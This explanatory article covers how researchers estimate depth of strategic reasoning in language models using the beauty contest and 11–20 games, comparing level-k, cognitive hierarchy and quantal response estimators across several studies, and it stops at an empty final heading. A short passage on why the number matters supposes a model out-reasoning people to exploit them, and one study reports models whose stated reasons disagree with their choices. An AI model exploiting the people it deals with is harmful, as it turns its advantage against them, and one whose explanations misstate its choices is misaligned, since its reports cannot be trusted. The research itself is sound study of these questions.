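# Measuring how many steps of strategic reasoning a language model performs in games

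## What does it mean for a language model to reason k steps deep?

In behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games, a player's depth of reasoning is the number of rounds of "I think that you think" the player goes through before choosing. Economists have estimated it since the 1990s from choices in simple laboratory games. Since about 2024, researchers have had language models play the same games and have reported the results in the same way, as a level, or number of steps, k.

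A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what that player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In equilibrium, players therefore respond optimally to their beliefs about one another, and those beliefs are correct. Models of reasoning depth drop the requirement that beliefs be correct. Players still respond optimally to what they expect, but they think about the others for only a few steps of reasoning, so their expectations may be wrong.

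### The beauty contest

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. The laboratory game named after this remark uses numbers instead of faces. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) made the following version standard. All players name a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to p times the average of all the numbers wins a prize. Everybody knows p, which is most often 2/3. Tied players split the prize, and the rest get nothing.

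For any p below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. Suppose it were otherwise, and take the highest number that anybody might name. The target, p times the average, must lie below it, so a player who planned to name that number would do better with a lower one. The same holds for every number above zero. Elimination leads to the same place more slowly. The average cannot exceed 100, so with p = 2/3 no target lies above 66.7. If all players see this, no target lies above 44.4; if all of them also know that the others see it, none lies above 29.6, and so on. Arriving at 0 takes infinitely many such rounds. (Where the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone naming 1 is an equilibrium too.)

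*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average for groups playing for the first time is typically between 20 and 35, and that it moves close to 0 only when the same people play repeatedly.

### The level-k model

Nagel's explanation is that people reason upward from a naive starting point and soon stop. In the level-k model, a level-0 player ignores the other players and names a number at random, or one that stands out. Nagel puts the result at 50. This assumed behaviour is called the level-0 anchor, and what it should be for a language model is disputed. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is at level 0 and names two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player believes that everyone else is at level 1 and names two-thirds of that. In general, a level-k player names 50 × p^k, which for p = 2/3 gives 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9 and so on towards 0.

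The same rule defines level-k reasoning in any game. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives it as a(k) = BR(a(k−1)), which means that the action at level k is the best response to the action at level k−1. The level-0 action, a(0), is specified separately.

In the beauty contest, the term "best response" is approximate in two ways. A player's own number counts towards the average, so against ten opponents who all name 50, the number that hits the target exactly is 32.3 rather than 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects made this correction. The winner also needs only to be the closest, so any number between about 12 and 50 would win against those opponents. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) therefore uses the term "best guess" for a guess aimed at the target itself.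 The numbers in the sequence 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 are best guesses in this sense.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

It is odd to suppose that a level-3 player, who has thought through what levels 1 and 2 would do, expects to meet nobody but level-2 players. Camerer and colleagues let each player expect a mixture instead. In their cognitive hierarchy model the share of players who do k steps of thinking follows a Poisson distribution,

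f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where τ (tau) is the average number of steps in the population. They chose this form because each extra step burdens working memory: if the ratio of k-step players to (k−1)-step players shrinks in proportion to 1/k, the Poisson distribution follows. A step-k player knows the relative shares of all the lower steps but believes that nobody else thinks as far as k. The model therefore cuts the distribution off below k and rescales what remains, so that the believed share of step-h players is

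g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h below k.

A step-1 player assumes everyone else is a step-0 player and guesses 33.3, as before. If τ = 1.5, a step-2 player assumes the others are a mix of step-0 and step-1 players, whose shares f(0) = 0.223 and f(1) = 0.335 rescale to 40% and 60%. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so the player guesses two-thirds of 40, or 26.7. Guesses for higher steps are calculated the same way.

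| Steps k | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The guesses in the last column level off just above 22 because even a player who reasons many steps deep expects to meet many opponents who reason only a few. The two models give similar guesses only when τ is large, because each player then puts nearly all the weight on opponents who reason exactly one step less.

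The two models also differ in that a level describes one player, while τ describes a population. If a study reports τ = 1.5 for a group, that is the estimated average number of steps across its members, each of whom takes a whole number of steps.

### The 11–20 game

The arithmetic in the beauty contest makes it harder to measure depth of reasoning, and players who have heard of the game's equilibrium may be tempted to choose it. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game that avoids both problems. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more.

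The obvious anchor here is 20, the largest sum on offer and the safe choice for someone who does not want to think about the opponent. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39. The best response to 19 is 18, and each further step lowers the request by one. A player does not need to be certain of the opponent's request to follow these steps. Anyone who puts the chance of facing 19 above 52.5% should ask for 18, regardless of how likely the other requests are. In the beauty contest, by contrast, any change in the expected mixture of opponents changes the best guess.

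No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because one player can always gain by asking for one less than the other or, against 11, by going back to 20. The equilibrium is instead a set of probabilities that makes several requests pay equally well. Asking for 20 always yields 20. Asking for 19 yields 19 plus 20 times the chance that the opponent asks for 20, so that chance must be 5% for the two requests to pay the same. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. Equilibrium players would therefore ask for 17 or less 70% of the time.

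### How deep people go

Nagel's subjects were students who played in groups of 15 to 18 for 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. Four of her sessions, with 67 students, used p = 2/3. In the first round, before anyone had seen a result, the average choice was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. She drew an interval around each predicted number, 30 to 37 for one step and 20 to 25 for two, and almost half of the choices fell into these two intervals. Across all her sessions, which included other values of p, only 6 to 10% of choices matched three or more steps. With p = 2/3, the best choice would have been about 25, so two steps was roughly the right depth. A student who chose the equilibrium, 0, would have lost.

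*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2002) took the game to newspaper and magazine readers, who had more time to think and so might be expected to reason further. The working paper of the same title (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) covers contests with p = 2/3 in the Financial Times, the Spanish business daily Expansión and the German science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft. About 7,900 people entered, with one to two weeks to reply and prizes that ranged from $600 in marks to a pair of transatlantic business-class tickets. The averages were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08, well below those in Nagel's classroom. In all three contests the most popular numbers were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, with little in between, and no entrant's comments described stopping at exactly four steps. The lower averages came largely from people who reasoned all the way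 to the equilibrium. The comparison with the classroom is imperfect because the experimenters could not stop readers from conferring, and the Financial Times printed a worked example in which 20 won.

Arad and Rubinstein gave the basic version of their game to 108 economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not yet studied game theory. The students played once, for money.

| Request | Level, counting from 20 | Equilibrium share | Students' share |
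|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% |

Almost three-quarters of the players asked for 17, 18 or 19. Arad and Rubinstein had expected such a simple game to bring out deeper reasoning than earlier ones, and were struck that it didn't. The Poisson model fits their data with τ = 2.36, but in that model every player who reasons three or more steps asks for 17, so it can't distinguish among those players' depths of reasoning. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, found similarly shallow play and little learning when people repeated the game.

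The most commonly used human benchmark is Camerer and colleagues' τ of about 1.5, which summarises 60 estimates from matrix games, market-entry games and games with mixed equilibria. The median of those estimates is 1.55, and the middle half runs from 0.98 to 2.21. For 24 beauty-contest data sets, the listed values have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, though parts of the article swap the two labels. The variation between groups matters more than these averages. The estimate is 1.0 for company chief executives, 1.1 for Nagel's students, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 3.7 for game theorists. In one variant, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled the estimate. Because human depth varies with the people and the game, anyone claiming that a language model reasons more deeply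 than humans needs to specify which humans.

### From people to language models

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one of them, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A sample is one independent answer to a given prompt. The temperature is a setting that controls how much the draws vary. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. A chain of thought is text in which the model works through the problem in stages before answering. Users can ask any model for one. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

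Researchers use a language model as an experimental subject by sending it the rules of a game many times. Kader and Lee told each of six models that it was one of 11 players in a beauty contest with p = 2/3, collected 100 independent answers from each, and likened this to a laboratory experiment with 100 people. They set the temperature at 0.5 and found that using 0.25 or 0.75 made little difference. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,000 separate sessions of the 11–20 game with each of eight models, also at a temperature of 0.5.

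Saying that a language model reasons k steps deep means that, in a particular game and under a particular prompt, its answers cluster around the one a player would reach after k rounds of best response from an assumed starting point. Gao and colleagues report that the models of early 2024, apart from GPT-3.5, stayed at levels 0 and 1, meaning that they mostly answered 20 and 19, whereas the most common human answer was 17. Kader and Lee place reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview at least one to two levels above ordinary models of the same period, meaning that the reasoning models guessed lower numbers in the beauty contest. These answers alone don't show what computation produced them.

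### Why anyone wants the number

Measuring depth of reasoning is useful in social science and market research, where some researchers propose replacing human subjects with language models, which are cheaper. If the research question involves strategy, such as how buyers respond to a competitor's expected price, the model has to think about others roughly as far as people do, so too much depth is as much of a fault as too little. Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game to test this, reasoning that a model that fails as a substitute in such a simple setting deserves little trust in a complicated one.

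Depth also affects how software agents interact. Kader and Lee mention agents that trade in financial markets, coordinate supply chains and negotiate, all of which have to anticipate other agents or people. The outcome depends on what each agent expects of the other. For example, two level-1 players in the 11–20 game both ask for 19 because each expects the other to ask for 20, so neither gets the bonus.

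The third reason is that deeper reasoners can exploit shallower ones. If one level-2 player joins ten level-1 players in a beauty contest, the level-1 players name 33.3 and the level-2 player names 22.2. The target is then about 21.5, so the level-2 player always wins. Kader and Lee see a risk for people who rely on a weaker model for advice while their counterparts use a stronger one. Zhang and Sarkar treat exploitation as an AI safety issue, because people quickly reach the limit of their own depth and a model that goes further could take advantage of them. But the advantage comes from predicting opponents correctly, and more depth does not always increase it. For example, a player who named 0 against the same ten would lose.

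### What an answer reveals

Experimenters observe only a number or some text and have to infer the depth from it, although all of these uses take for granted that the depth can be read off. Someone who names 33 in a beauty contest may have taken two-thirds of 50, may like the number, or may remember it from an article about the game. Zhang and Sarkar place this among the well-known problems of inferring beliefs or reasoning from behaviour alone, where several hidden states can lead to the same act.

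A player's choice can match a level of reasoning that the player did not carry out. Arad and Rubinstein found this in their own data, even though they had designed their game to avoid it. Every request from 11 to 20 counts as some level by definition, so a scorer with only the numbers would have credited some of their students with six or more steps. But when the students were asked to explain their choices after the game, nobody who had requested 15 or less described five or more steps of reasoning, and many said they had guessed. In Lindner and Sutter's experiment, time pressure moved subjects closer to equilibrium play, which puts half its weight on 15 and 16, the requests that count as five and four steps. Scoring by level would therefore have credited subjects with more steps when they had less time to think. Lindner and Sutter suggest that time pressure made the higher numbers less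 appealing, and that the match with equilibrium may be a coincidence.

Written explanations are easy to collect from language models, since a chain of thought often includes a prediction of what the opponent will do. But the explanation is a separate output and may not agree with the choice. Gao and colleagues found discrepancies between their models' stated reasons and the requests the models made. Zhang and Sarkar therefore take two readings from each game, one from the belief stated in the text and one from the action submitted, and check whether they match. A match shows that the text and the action are consistent, but not that the reasoning in the text produced the action.

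## How is a depth estimated from answers in a guessing game?

Researchers have at least five ways to estimate depth of reasoning from guesses in a beauty contest, and they can give different results for the same guesses. To illustrate them, suppose ten players in a contest with p = 2/3 guess 67, 50, 35, 33, 33, 25, 22, 22, 15 and 0. The average is 30.2 and the target is two-thirds of that, or 20.1, so the two players who guessed 22 share the prize.

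### Nearest level

The simplest method matches each guess to the closest number that the level-k model predicts. The model predicts 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 and 9.9 for levels 0 to 4, and 0 for a player who reasons all the way to equilibrium. In the example, this method puts two players at level 0, three at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and one at equilibrium.

The method assumes that every guess comes from one of the levels on the list. A guess of 67 matches no level's prediction, but it counts as level 0 because 50 is the closest number available. If the list ended at level 4, the guess of 0 would count as level 4. Narrow intervals such as Nagel's avoid these forced matches but leave many guesses unclassified. Levels 0 and 1 are almost 17 apart, while levels 3 and 4 are only 5 apart, so an error of 4 in a guess can change the estimated level of a player at level 3 or 4 but not of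 one at level 0 or 1.

### Continuous depth

A second method solves the level-k formula x = 50 × p^k for k:

k = log(x/50) / log(p)

Each guess x then gets a decimal depth. A guess of 35 has depth 0.88, and a guess of 25 has depth 1.71. Guesses above 50 have negative depth, and a guess of 0 has infinite depth.

Averaging these depths is risky. The mean is 1.2 for the nine players who did not name 0, but including the player who did makes it infinite. If that player had named 1 instead, their depth would be 9.6 and the group's mean 2.1, although the average guess would hardly change. The median is 1.4 whether that player names 0 or 1, so it is the safer summary.

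The formula also assumes an anchor, and moving it from 50 to 100 adds 1.7 to every depth. Fractional depths have no direct meaning in the level-k model, where players take whole steps. A depth of 1.71 may come from a level-2 player who was slightly off, or from a player who started somewhere other than 50.

### A mixture of levels with noise

Neither method allows for error. Someone who works out 33.3 may still write 35, and someone who picks a number blindly may land on 22. A mixture model assumes that the guesses come from several types of player, each with a typical guess and some noise around it, and estimates how common each type is. Kader and Lee use six types: a random type, levels 1 to 4, and a type that plays the equilibrium. If f_k is the share of type k and l_k the guess that the level-k model predicts for it, the log-likelihood of the guesses x_1, x_2 and so on is

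log L = Σ_i ln [ f_0/101 + Σ_k f_k h(x_i − l_k) ]

h is the probability of missing the predicted guess by a given amount. For h, Kader and Lee use a binomial distribution centred on zero, which is roughly a bell curve for whole numbers. The 1/101 is the probability that the random type names any given whole number from 0 to 100. Maximum likelihood means choosing the shares and the spread of the noise that make the observed guesses most probable.

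If the noise in the example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the best-fitting shares are 26% for the random type, a little over 28% each for levels 1 and 2, just under 9% each for level 3 and equilibrium, and 0% for level 4. The fit also gives the odds for each guess.

| Guess | Nearest level | Continuous depth | Most probable type in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 0 | −0.72 | random, 100% |
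| 50 | 0 | 0 | random, 100% |
| 35 | 1 | 0.88 | level 1, 94% |
| 33 (twice) | 1 | 1.02 | level 1, 96% |
| 25 | 2 | 1.71 | level 2, 89% |
| 22 (twice) | 2 | 2.02 | level 2, 96% |
| 15 | 3 | 2.97 | level 3, 87% |
| 0 | equilibrium | infinite | equilibrium, 87% |

In this model, the random type represents level 0 and also absorbs any guess that no higher type explains. Kader and Lee need it because the likelihood of the whole sample would be zero if the model gave even one observed guess a probability of zero. A large share at level 0 can therefore mean that many players ignored their opponents, or that many reasoned in a way the model doesn't include.

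The output is a set of shares. To turn it into one number, a researcher has to decide how many steps the equilibrium type took, which the data can't determine. The researcher also has to decide where to end the list of levels. Zhang and Sarkar mention another study of language models that stopped at four because higher types no longer improved the fit.

### Fitting τ

The mixture model leaves the shares free. The cognitive hierarchy model ties them all to τ through the Poisson distribution, so the fit has to find only τ and the noise. The predicted guesses change with τ as well, because a step-k player names p times the average guess they expect from the lower steps:

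s_k = p × [ g_k(0) s_0 + g_k(1) s_1 + … + g_k(k−1) s_(k−1) ]

Kader and Lee's printed formula for the beauty contest leaves out p, so taken literally, it would have players at every step name 50. Their worked example in words does multiply by p, and *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) prints the formula with p included.

One way to fit τ is to choose the value that makes the predicted average equal the observed one. The ten guesses average 30.2, which gives τ = 1.9. Maximum likelihood, with the same noise as before and no separate equilibrium type, gives about 1.5. The estimates differ mainly because matching the average treats the extreme guesses, 0 and 15, as evidence of depth, while they have almost no effect on the likelihood estimate. At τ = 1.5, no step in the model produces a guess below about 22, so the likelihood fit treats both as random play.

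Ten guesses are also too few to estimate τ precisely. Moving τ from 1.5 to 1 lowers the log-likelihood by about 1.5, and moving it to 2 lowers it by about 0.9, but the usual 95% test rejects a value only if the drop exceeds 1.9. At τ = 0 every player guesses at random, so each guess has a probability of 1/101. If the hierarchy fits a set of guesses badly, the best estimate can therefore be zero even though the guesses are far from evenly spread.

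### Truncated quantal response

In the last two methods, errors have nothing to do with what they cost. Quantal response is noisy best response, in which players make cheap mistakes often and expensive ones rarely. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, combine it with the Poisson hierarchy. A step-k player works out the expected payoff U_k(a) of each action a, given their beliefs about the lower steps, and chooses it with probability

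P_k(a) = exp(γ k U_k(a)) / Σ_b exp(γ k U_k(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b. The parameter γ (gamma) measures precision. At γ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at large γ the player nearly always takes the best one. Because k multiplies γ, deeper players are also more precise in this model. "Truncated" means that a player's beliefs include only opponents who reason fewer steps than the player does. Estimating τ and γ together can keep careless play from being mistaken for shallow play.

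Applying this to the ten guesses requires a payoff for near misses. If the payoff falls with the square of the distance from the target, the formula produces a bell curve around the guess for each step k, with variance 1/(2γk). The best fit is τ = 1.7 with γ = 0.3, which means that a step-1 player typically misses by 1.3 and a step-3 player by less than 1. But τ = 1.0 with γ = 0.005 fits almost as well, with a log-likelihood only slightly more than 1 lower, even though a step-1 player then typically misses by 10. Ten guesses are too few to distinguish clearly between a group of fairly deep, careful players and a group of shallower, careless ones.

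Jia and colleagues used 13 matrix games, whose payoffs fit in a small table, instead of a beauty contest. They collected 30 answers per game from each of 22 models. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest estimated depth (τ) in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five, including some ties. All three are reasoning models. Estimates for a single model varied widely between games, with o1 at 4.741 in the basic competitive game and 0.143 in the basic mixed-motive game.

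The γ values in Jia and colleagues' appendix give reason to distrust many of these depths. If γ is 0, players at every step choose at random, so the likelihood is the same for every τ and the reported depth is arbitrary. The appendix lists 208 estimates of γ across 16 of the models, and 79 of them are 0.000. GLM-4 has a γ of 0.000 in 12 of the 13 games, yet its τ in those games ranges from 0.17 to 1.49. This problem also weakens the finding that small models sometimes outdo large ones. In the basic competitive game, Llama 3.1 has a τ of 1.298 with 8 billion parameters and 0.988 with 405 billion, but the smaller model's γ is 0.000. Jia and colleagues do compare each fit with pure chance, and they advise reading fits close to chance as random play.

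A high τ can also reflect consistency rather than deeper reasoning. The basic mixed-motive game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which one of the two actions gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Choosing that action takes at most one step of reasoning, and players at every step above 0 prefer it. If noise is low, its predicted share is 1 − e^(−τ)/2. By this formula, o1's τ of 0.143 corresponds to taking the better action 17 times out of 30. Taking it 29 times would give a τ of 2.7, and with 30 out of 30 the likelihood keeps rising as τ grows, so there is no finite estimate.

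### Kader and Lee's six models

Kader and Lee give the most detailed estimates for the beauty contest. They tested six models dating from between 2023 and May 2025, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. The prompt asked each model to act as a human decision maker, described the ten opponents as human, and included two worked examples, one of which had 14 as the winning number. Before the game, they asked each model questions about the rules and had it choose a best response to ten given numbers, repeating each question 25 times, and all six models passed.

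They then fitted τ to each model's 100 answers by maximum likelihood. To get a 95% interval, they used the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing 100 of the original answers with replacement and refitting τ each time. They also repeated the experiment with small changes to the game. In one version, the prompt didn't state the number of players, and in another, the target was two-thirds of the median instead of the average.

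| Player | τ, standard game | 95% interval | τ, number of players not stated | τ, median version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 2.23 to 2.46 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 2.39 to 2.72 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 2.87 to 2.87 | 1.26 | 2.87 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 to 4.23 | 2.15 | 2.45 |
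| o1-preview | 4.42 | 4.00 to 4.77 | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Humans | 0.00 | 0.00 to 1.09 | 3.01 | 2.46 |

In the standard game, Kader and Lee's ranking of reasoning models above ordinary ones rests on o1-preview and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking. The third reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scores below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model, and its interval overlaps with GPT-4's. The interval for Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking runs from 0.00 to 4.23, so the estimate is compatible with anything from random play to more than four steps. This is probably because the hierarchy fits well at a τ near 4 in some of the resampled data sets, while in others the fit fails and τ falls back to zero, which means random play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's interval has no width, which suggests that nearly all its answers were the same, but this is little evidence of how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

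The estimate of 4.42 for o1-preview is also hard to interpret because Kader and Lee's estimation has only one type above four steps, the one that plays the equilibrium. A Poisson distribution with an average of 4.42 places 45% of players above four steps. The estimate therefore indicates that o1-preview's guesses were low, but it doesn't distinguish five steps from ten.

The estimated depth also depends on which hierarchy a researcher fits. Kader and Lee's level-k fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about level 2 in the standard game. Fitting the cognitive hierarchy model to the same answers gives a τ of 2.87, which is higher because guesses in that model fall more slowly with each added step of reasoning.

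Small changes to the game changed the estimates substantially. GPT-4's estimate fell from 2.39 to 0.83 when the prompt left out the number of players, although that number makes almost no difference to a good answer. When p was 1/2, GPT-4's estimate fell to 0.56 and o1-preview's fell to 2.52. When p was 4/3, every model scored below 1.

The human estimates are the least stable. In the standard game, the human data come from Nagel's students, and the estimate is 0.00, whereas Camerer and colleagues found 1.1. Matching the students' average guess also gives about 1.1. Most of the gap must therefore come from the estimator, presumably because the students' choices were so scattered that random play fitted them better than any hierarchy did. In the median version, the human estimate is 2.46, with an interval that again reaches down to 0.00. Those data come from a different experiment, a beauty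 contest with children that Hermes and Schunk published in 2022, so both the participants and the rule differ between the two estimates.

One of Kader and Lee's comparisons avoids the problem because it uses no model of depth. They tested whether the models' raw guesses were lower overall than those of Nagel's 67 students. Guesses from GPT-4 and the three reasoning models were lower, but the test gave no clear direction for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This supports the claim that some models guessed closer to equilibrium than the students did, but it does not show how many steps of reasoning they took.

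### Why Lu found lower depths

Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, instead found average depths between 0 and 1, below those of human subjects. The data cover 150 one-shot contests among nine models from around 2023, one of which never produced a usable answer. Answers could range from 0 to an upper limit that the experimenters drew at random for each contest, up to 1,000. Lu rescaled the answers to a range of 0 to 100 and calculated a continuous depth for each, starting from the middle of the range.

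| Model | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| ChatGLM3 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Baichuan 2 | 51.2 | 50.0 |
| PaLM | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 1 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| Claude 2 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.9 | 33.3 |

The disagreement with Kader and Lee comes partly from the choice of models. Lu tested no reasoning models, and half of the models tested named numbers near the middle of the range.

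Both studies tested GPT-4, so the choice of models can't explain the difference in its results, unless they used different versions. The estimator doesn't fully explain it either, because fitting τ to Lu's average of 41.1 for GPT-4 gives about 0.7, still far below Kader and Lee's 2.39. The guesses themselves must have differed, since Kader and Lee found that GPT-4 guessed lower than Nagel's students, who averaged 36.73. The most likely cause is the prompt. Lu gave the models an unfamiliar range each time, whereas Kader and Lee used the textbook range of 0 to 100 and included an example in which a low number won. Small changes in wording can have a large effect, as when GPT-4 dropped steeply after Kader and Lee left out the number of players.

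The choice of estimator still affects how to interpret Lu's results. GPT-4's most common answer was 44, which is roughly 100 reduced by a third twice. That answer has a depth of 0.3 if counted from the middle of the range, but 2 if counted from the top. Lu tried both starting points, and counting from the top raised the models' average depths from between 0 and 1 to between 1 and 2.5. ChatGLM3 shows the weakness of averaging continuous depths. Its average guess was above 50, yet Lu places it among the deeper models. A few very low answers are enough to produce that result, and Lu notes that ChatGLM3's depth varied a great deal.

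### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a depth estimate from a beauty contest for the leading models of 2026. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) converts answers to levels from an anchor of 50, but it tests models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds Nagel's experiment for language models and scores whether their guesses cluster and converge as her participants' guesses did, but it does not estimate depth.

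*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports win rates for 20 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best win only 17% of their beauty contests. Depth can't be estimated from a win rate, because a model can lose by reasoning either too few or too many steps for its opponents.

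## Where does the counting of steps start?

Every estimate of depth counts steps from a level-0 player. The level-k model doesn't specify what that player does, so the researcher has to assume it. A different assumption can change the estimated depth of the same answer by several steps.

### The answer 44.44

Teo had Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, play a beauty contest with 18 players and p = 2/3. The version with 32 billion parameters answered 44.44 at all five temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.3, with almost no variation. Teo counts levels from 50, which gives a depth of 0.29, or 0 to the nearest whole level. But like GPT-4's 44 in Lu's contests, 44.44 is 100 reduced by a third twice. The answer is therefore exactly two steps deep if the count starts at 100, the highest number allowed, and one step deep if it starts at 66.7, the highest value the target can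 take. Teo does not derive the answer from either number, so these alternative depths are only arithmetic.

The same digits at every temperature suggest that the model multiplied something by 2/3 or remembered the result, rather than picking a number a little below 50. Counting from 100 is also awkward, because it implies a level-1 player who expects everyone to name 100, a number that cannot sensibly win. The model may instead have lowered the upper limit on the target twice, as in the elimination argument, and then named the limit itself. Changing the range would help to test whether the model starts from the midpoint. If players could name numbers from 20 to 100, the midpoint would rise to 60 while the top stayed at 100. An answer that remained at 44.44 would be evidence against the midpoint as the starting point, though it could still come from memory.

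### The candidates

Researchers have used four main descriptions of a level-0 player. The player may choose at random, with every action equally likely, which in the beauty contest gives an average of 50. The player may pick a number that stands out, such as 20 in the 11–20 game. A cautious player takes the action with the best worst case. Finally, a player may ignore the opponent and maximise whatever part of the payoff does not depend on anyone else. (Signalling games have an anchor of their own, a sender who tells the truth.)

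In the 11–20 game, the choice among these starting points hardly matters. Salience, caution and ignoring the opponent all lead to a request of 20, to which the best response is 19. The best response to a random opponent is also 19, because any request below 20 has a 10% chance of earning the bonus, which adds 2 on average. Requesting 19 therefore yields 21 on average, compared with 20 for requesting 20.

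The starting point is less clear in the beauty contest. No number guarantees a prize, and each number's payoff depends on what the other players choose, so a player who is cautious or ignores the others has no reason to pick any particular number. The starting point could still be a random choice or a salient number, but several numbers could be salient.

### A rule for choosing the anchor

Zhang and Sarkar propose a rule for deriving the anchor from a game's payoffs. The anchor is the action that would pay the most if the player received every bonus regardless of what they did. In their modified 11–20 game, players receive the amount they request, from 50 to 70, plus 24 if they request exactly two less than their opponent or 8 if they request exactly one less. With both bonuses granted, a request of s pays s + 32, so the anchor is 70.

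Their all-pay auction has two players who bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids whether they win or lose. The higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6. If a player is assumed to receive both amounts, a bid of s yields 18 − s, which is highest at s = 0. A player can't both win and tie, but adding a constant doesn't change which bid is best. A cautious player would also bid 0, since a losing bidder still pays.

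The other descriptions of level 0 sometimes disagree with this rule. Zhang and Sarkar also use a Nash demand game, in which two players each demand from 1 to 20 out of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other player gets nothing. The table compares the rule with a cautious anchor and a random one, calculated from the same payoffs.

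| Game | Anchor under the rule | Level 1 from that anchor | Cautious choice | Level 1 if level 0 is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Modified 11–20 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| All-pay auction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Nash demand | 20 | 19 | 10 | 10 |

A bid of 10 in the auction takes ten steps from an anchor of 0. It takes one step if the anchor is an opponent who bids at random, because each extra unit bid costs 1 and raises the expected prize by slightly more than 1. In the Nash demand game, the cautious demand is 10, which always earns at least 8. The best response to 10 is also 10, so with a cautious anchor, players at every level would demand 10.

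In half of their experiment, Zhang and Sarkar avoid this ambiguity by describing the level-0 player in the prompt. The auction prompt, for instance, describes someone who would rather not bid at all than risk losing money. Those trials test whether a model can take a given number of steps from a stated starting point, but not where it would start on its own.

In the other half, the models received no such description but could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices. When the opponent was at level 9 in the modified 11–20 game and usually asked for 52, the correct answer was 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 default. The models may instead have asked for 70 because it paid more on average than the "correct" answer. A request of 50 earns 74 if the opponent asks for 52, but little more than 50 on average otherwise,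 so it beats a certain 70 only if the opponent asks for 52 more than 83% of the time. Under Zhang and Sarkar's sampling formula, even at its least noisy setting, the opponent does so about 76% of the time. Undercutting pays better against an opponent one level lower, and in that case the models' choices followed the opponent's level. A model that has considered its opponent carefully can therefore still give an answer equal to the anchor.

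### Why random play is not always level 0

Kader and Lee treat random choice as level 0 in the beauty contest but as a separate type in the 11–20 game. In that game, their level-0 player asks for 20 because it is safe, while the random type picks any of the ten requests with equal probability.

The separation also affects the scores. Because every request counts as some level, a player who chose at random would appear to reason 4.5 steps deep on average. Kader and Lee end their list at level 4, a request of 16, and assign requests of 15 or less to the random type. As a result, a player who actually took five steps would count as random.

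### Where people say they start

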